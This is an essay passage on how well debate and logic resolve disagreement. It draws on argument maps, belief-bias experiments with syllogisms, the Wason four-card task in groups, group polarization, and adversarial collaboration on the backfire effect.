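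According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks logical norms apply primarily to conversations between people and only secondarily to private thought. This fits debate well, since someone who asserts two premises in public can fairly be asked to accept what the premises entail or withdraw one of them.

### Finding the premise on which people differ

Before hearing the argument about Maria, the two colleagues could only disagree about where she was. Now they know what to check. If they find her name on the rota and she really is on the train, the premise that everyone on the rota is in the office must be false. Here logic helps the side that is right, because the disputed premises are easier to check than the conclusion.

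Logical argument doesn't always give an advantage to the side that is right. Another of Gwern's examples starts from the view that killing and eating dogs is wrong because dogs are intelligent and can suffer. By the same reasoning, eating pigs seems wrong too. Some people will stop eating pigs, and others will decide that eating dogs is acceptable. The argument shows that the two opinions are connected, but nobody can look up which one to change.

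Alexander is now sceptical about attempts to improve debate by laying out its logic. In May 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* explained why he turns down grant applications for "argument maps", diagrams that link premises to conclusions. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns were bad because they hurt the economy. Getting from the premise to the conclusion requires knowing how large the harm was, what other harms and benefits lockdowns had, and how to weigh them. Even if the benefits outweighed the harms, someone might still object to lockdowns on civil rights grounds. He thinks adding all this to the diagram makes it too complicated to be useful.

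He also thinks arguments rarely depend on a factual error or a named fallacy. When opponents refute a specific claim, people usually drop it and continue on other grounds. He joined a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI, and the closest it came to an answer was that people weigh kinds of evidence differently. Some trusted a theoretical argument that AI could improve very rapidly, while others trusted the general rule that things rarely change so fast.

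Jamie Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, replies that maps are mainly for people outside the argument, such as officials who have to vote on an issue they haven't had time to study. Joyce runs the Society Library, which mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. The map took about 8,000 hours and contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. Joyce thinks a good map should contain the questions that Alexander lists about lockdowns.

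These positions are compatible, because a map can show a careful reader which premises an argument needs and still be little help to two people who weigh the evidence differently. Joyce gives examples of organisations that have asked for maps, but no test of whether readers of maps reach more accurate conclusions.

### Judging arguments by their conclusions

If people could reliably tell valid arguments from invalid ones, a debater defending a false conclusion would need at least one false premise to convince them. Psychologists have tested this ability by asking people to take an argument's premises as true and say whether the conclusion must follow. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three such experiments, which used both believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table shows how often people accepted the conclusions.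 The figures in the middle column come from the first experiment and are also reported in Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015).

| Argument | First experiment | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid, believable:** No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | 92% | 89% |
| **Valid, unbelievable:** No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. | 46% | 56% |
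| **Invalid, believable:** No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 71% |
| **Invalid, unbelievable:** No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. So some millionaires are not rich people. | 8% | 10% |

The argument about addictive things is invalid because its premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. In the first experiment, people accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments for unbelievable ones. This puts a debater whose true conclusion sounds false at a disadvantage. But validity also mattered. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people accepted 56% of the valid arguments and only 10% of the invalid ones over all three experiments.

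Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations for belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses the time people spend inspecting problems to support a third view, that people respond to belief and logic in parallel and need extra time when the two conflict.

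Later work confirmed the bias but changed how psychologists interpret it. In 2018 Dries Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants in total. They found that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid, whether or not it is, but generally doesn't change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The bias also affects how people judge political arguments. In 2019 Anup Gampa and colleagues published three studies in which American liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flaws in arguments for the other side's conclusions.

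That pattern gives some support to debate between opponents. Each side notices mistakes the other misses, so if they listened to each other, they could catch more together than either would alone.

### Groups and the four cards

Groups reason much better than individuals on at least one famous puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check whether they follow this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

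The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 can break the rule, because the rule doesn't require a vowel behind an even number.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil published an experiment with 143 American students. Only 9% of the 32 who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. The discussions probably produced some correct answers that nobody had at the start, because if 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40% of such groups would have included a solver. With only 20 groups the figures are rough, but later work found something similar. Georgi Karadzhov and colleagues collected 500 online group discussions of the puzzle. In 64% of them, the participants found a better solution than they had found alone. Among the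 groups that ended with a correct answer, 43.8% had no member who had solved it beforehand.

Someone who sees the answer can prove it to the others by asking what would happen if the 7 had an A on the back. Everyone has accepted the rule and knows what is on the table, so they have to agree that this card would break it. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed the conditions under which one correct member can be expected to persuade a group:

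- The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic.
- It has enough information to solve the problem.
- The members who are wrong can recognise a correct solution when they see one.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Disputes about premises often fail the first two conditions. Psychologists have studied the second by giving each member of a group different facts about a set of options, such as job candidates, so that the group can identify the best one only by combining their facts. People tend to discuss the facts they all share. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu and colleagues found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information.

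Discussion can also move people in opposite directions. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked ten small groups in Colorado to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, while groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. If these questions have right answers, the groups can't all have moved towards them. But the members of each group already largely agreed with one another, so this wasn't the debate between opponents that Alexander had in mind.

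Alexander's 2017 essay describes a better model for disputes about premises. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had published a study in which correcting people's false beliefs sometimes strengthened them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tried to replicate this "backfire effect" and found the opposite. The four researchers then designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that corrections mostly did not backfire. They could settle much of their disagreement because they agreed on what kind of evidence would count against either side. People who disagree about lockdowns could study the effect on employment this way, but an experiment would not settle how much weight to give civil rights.
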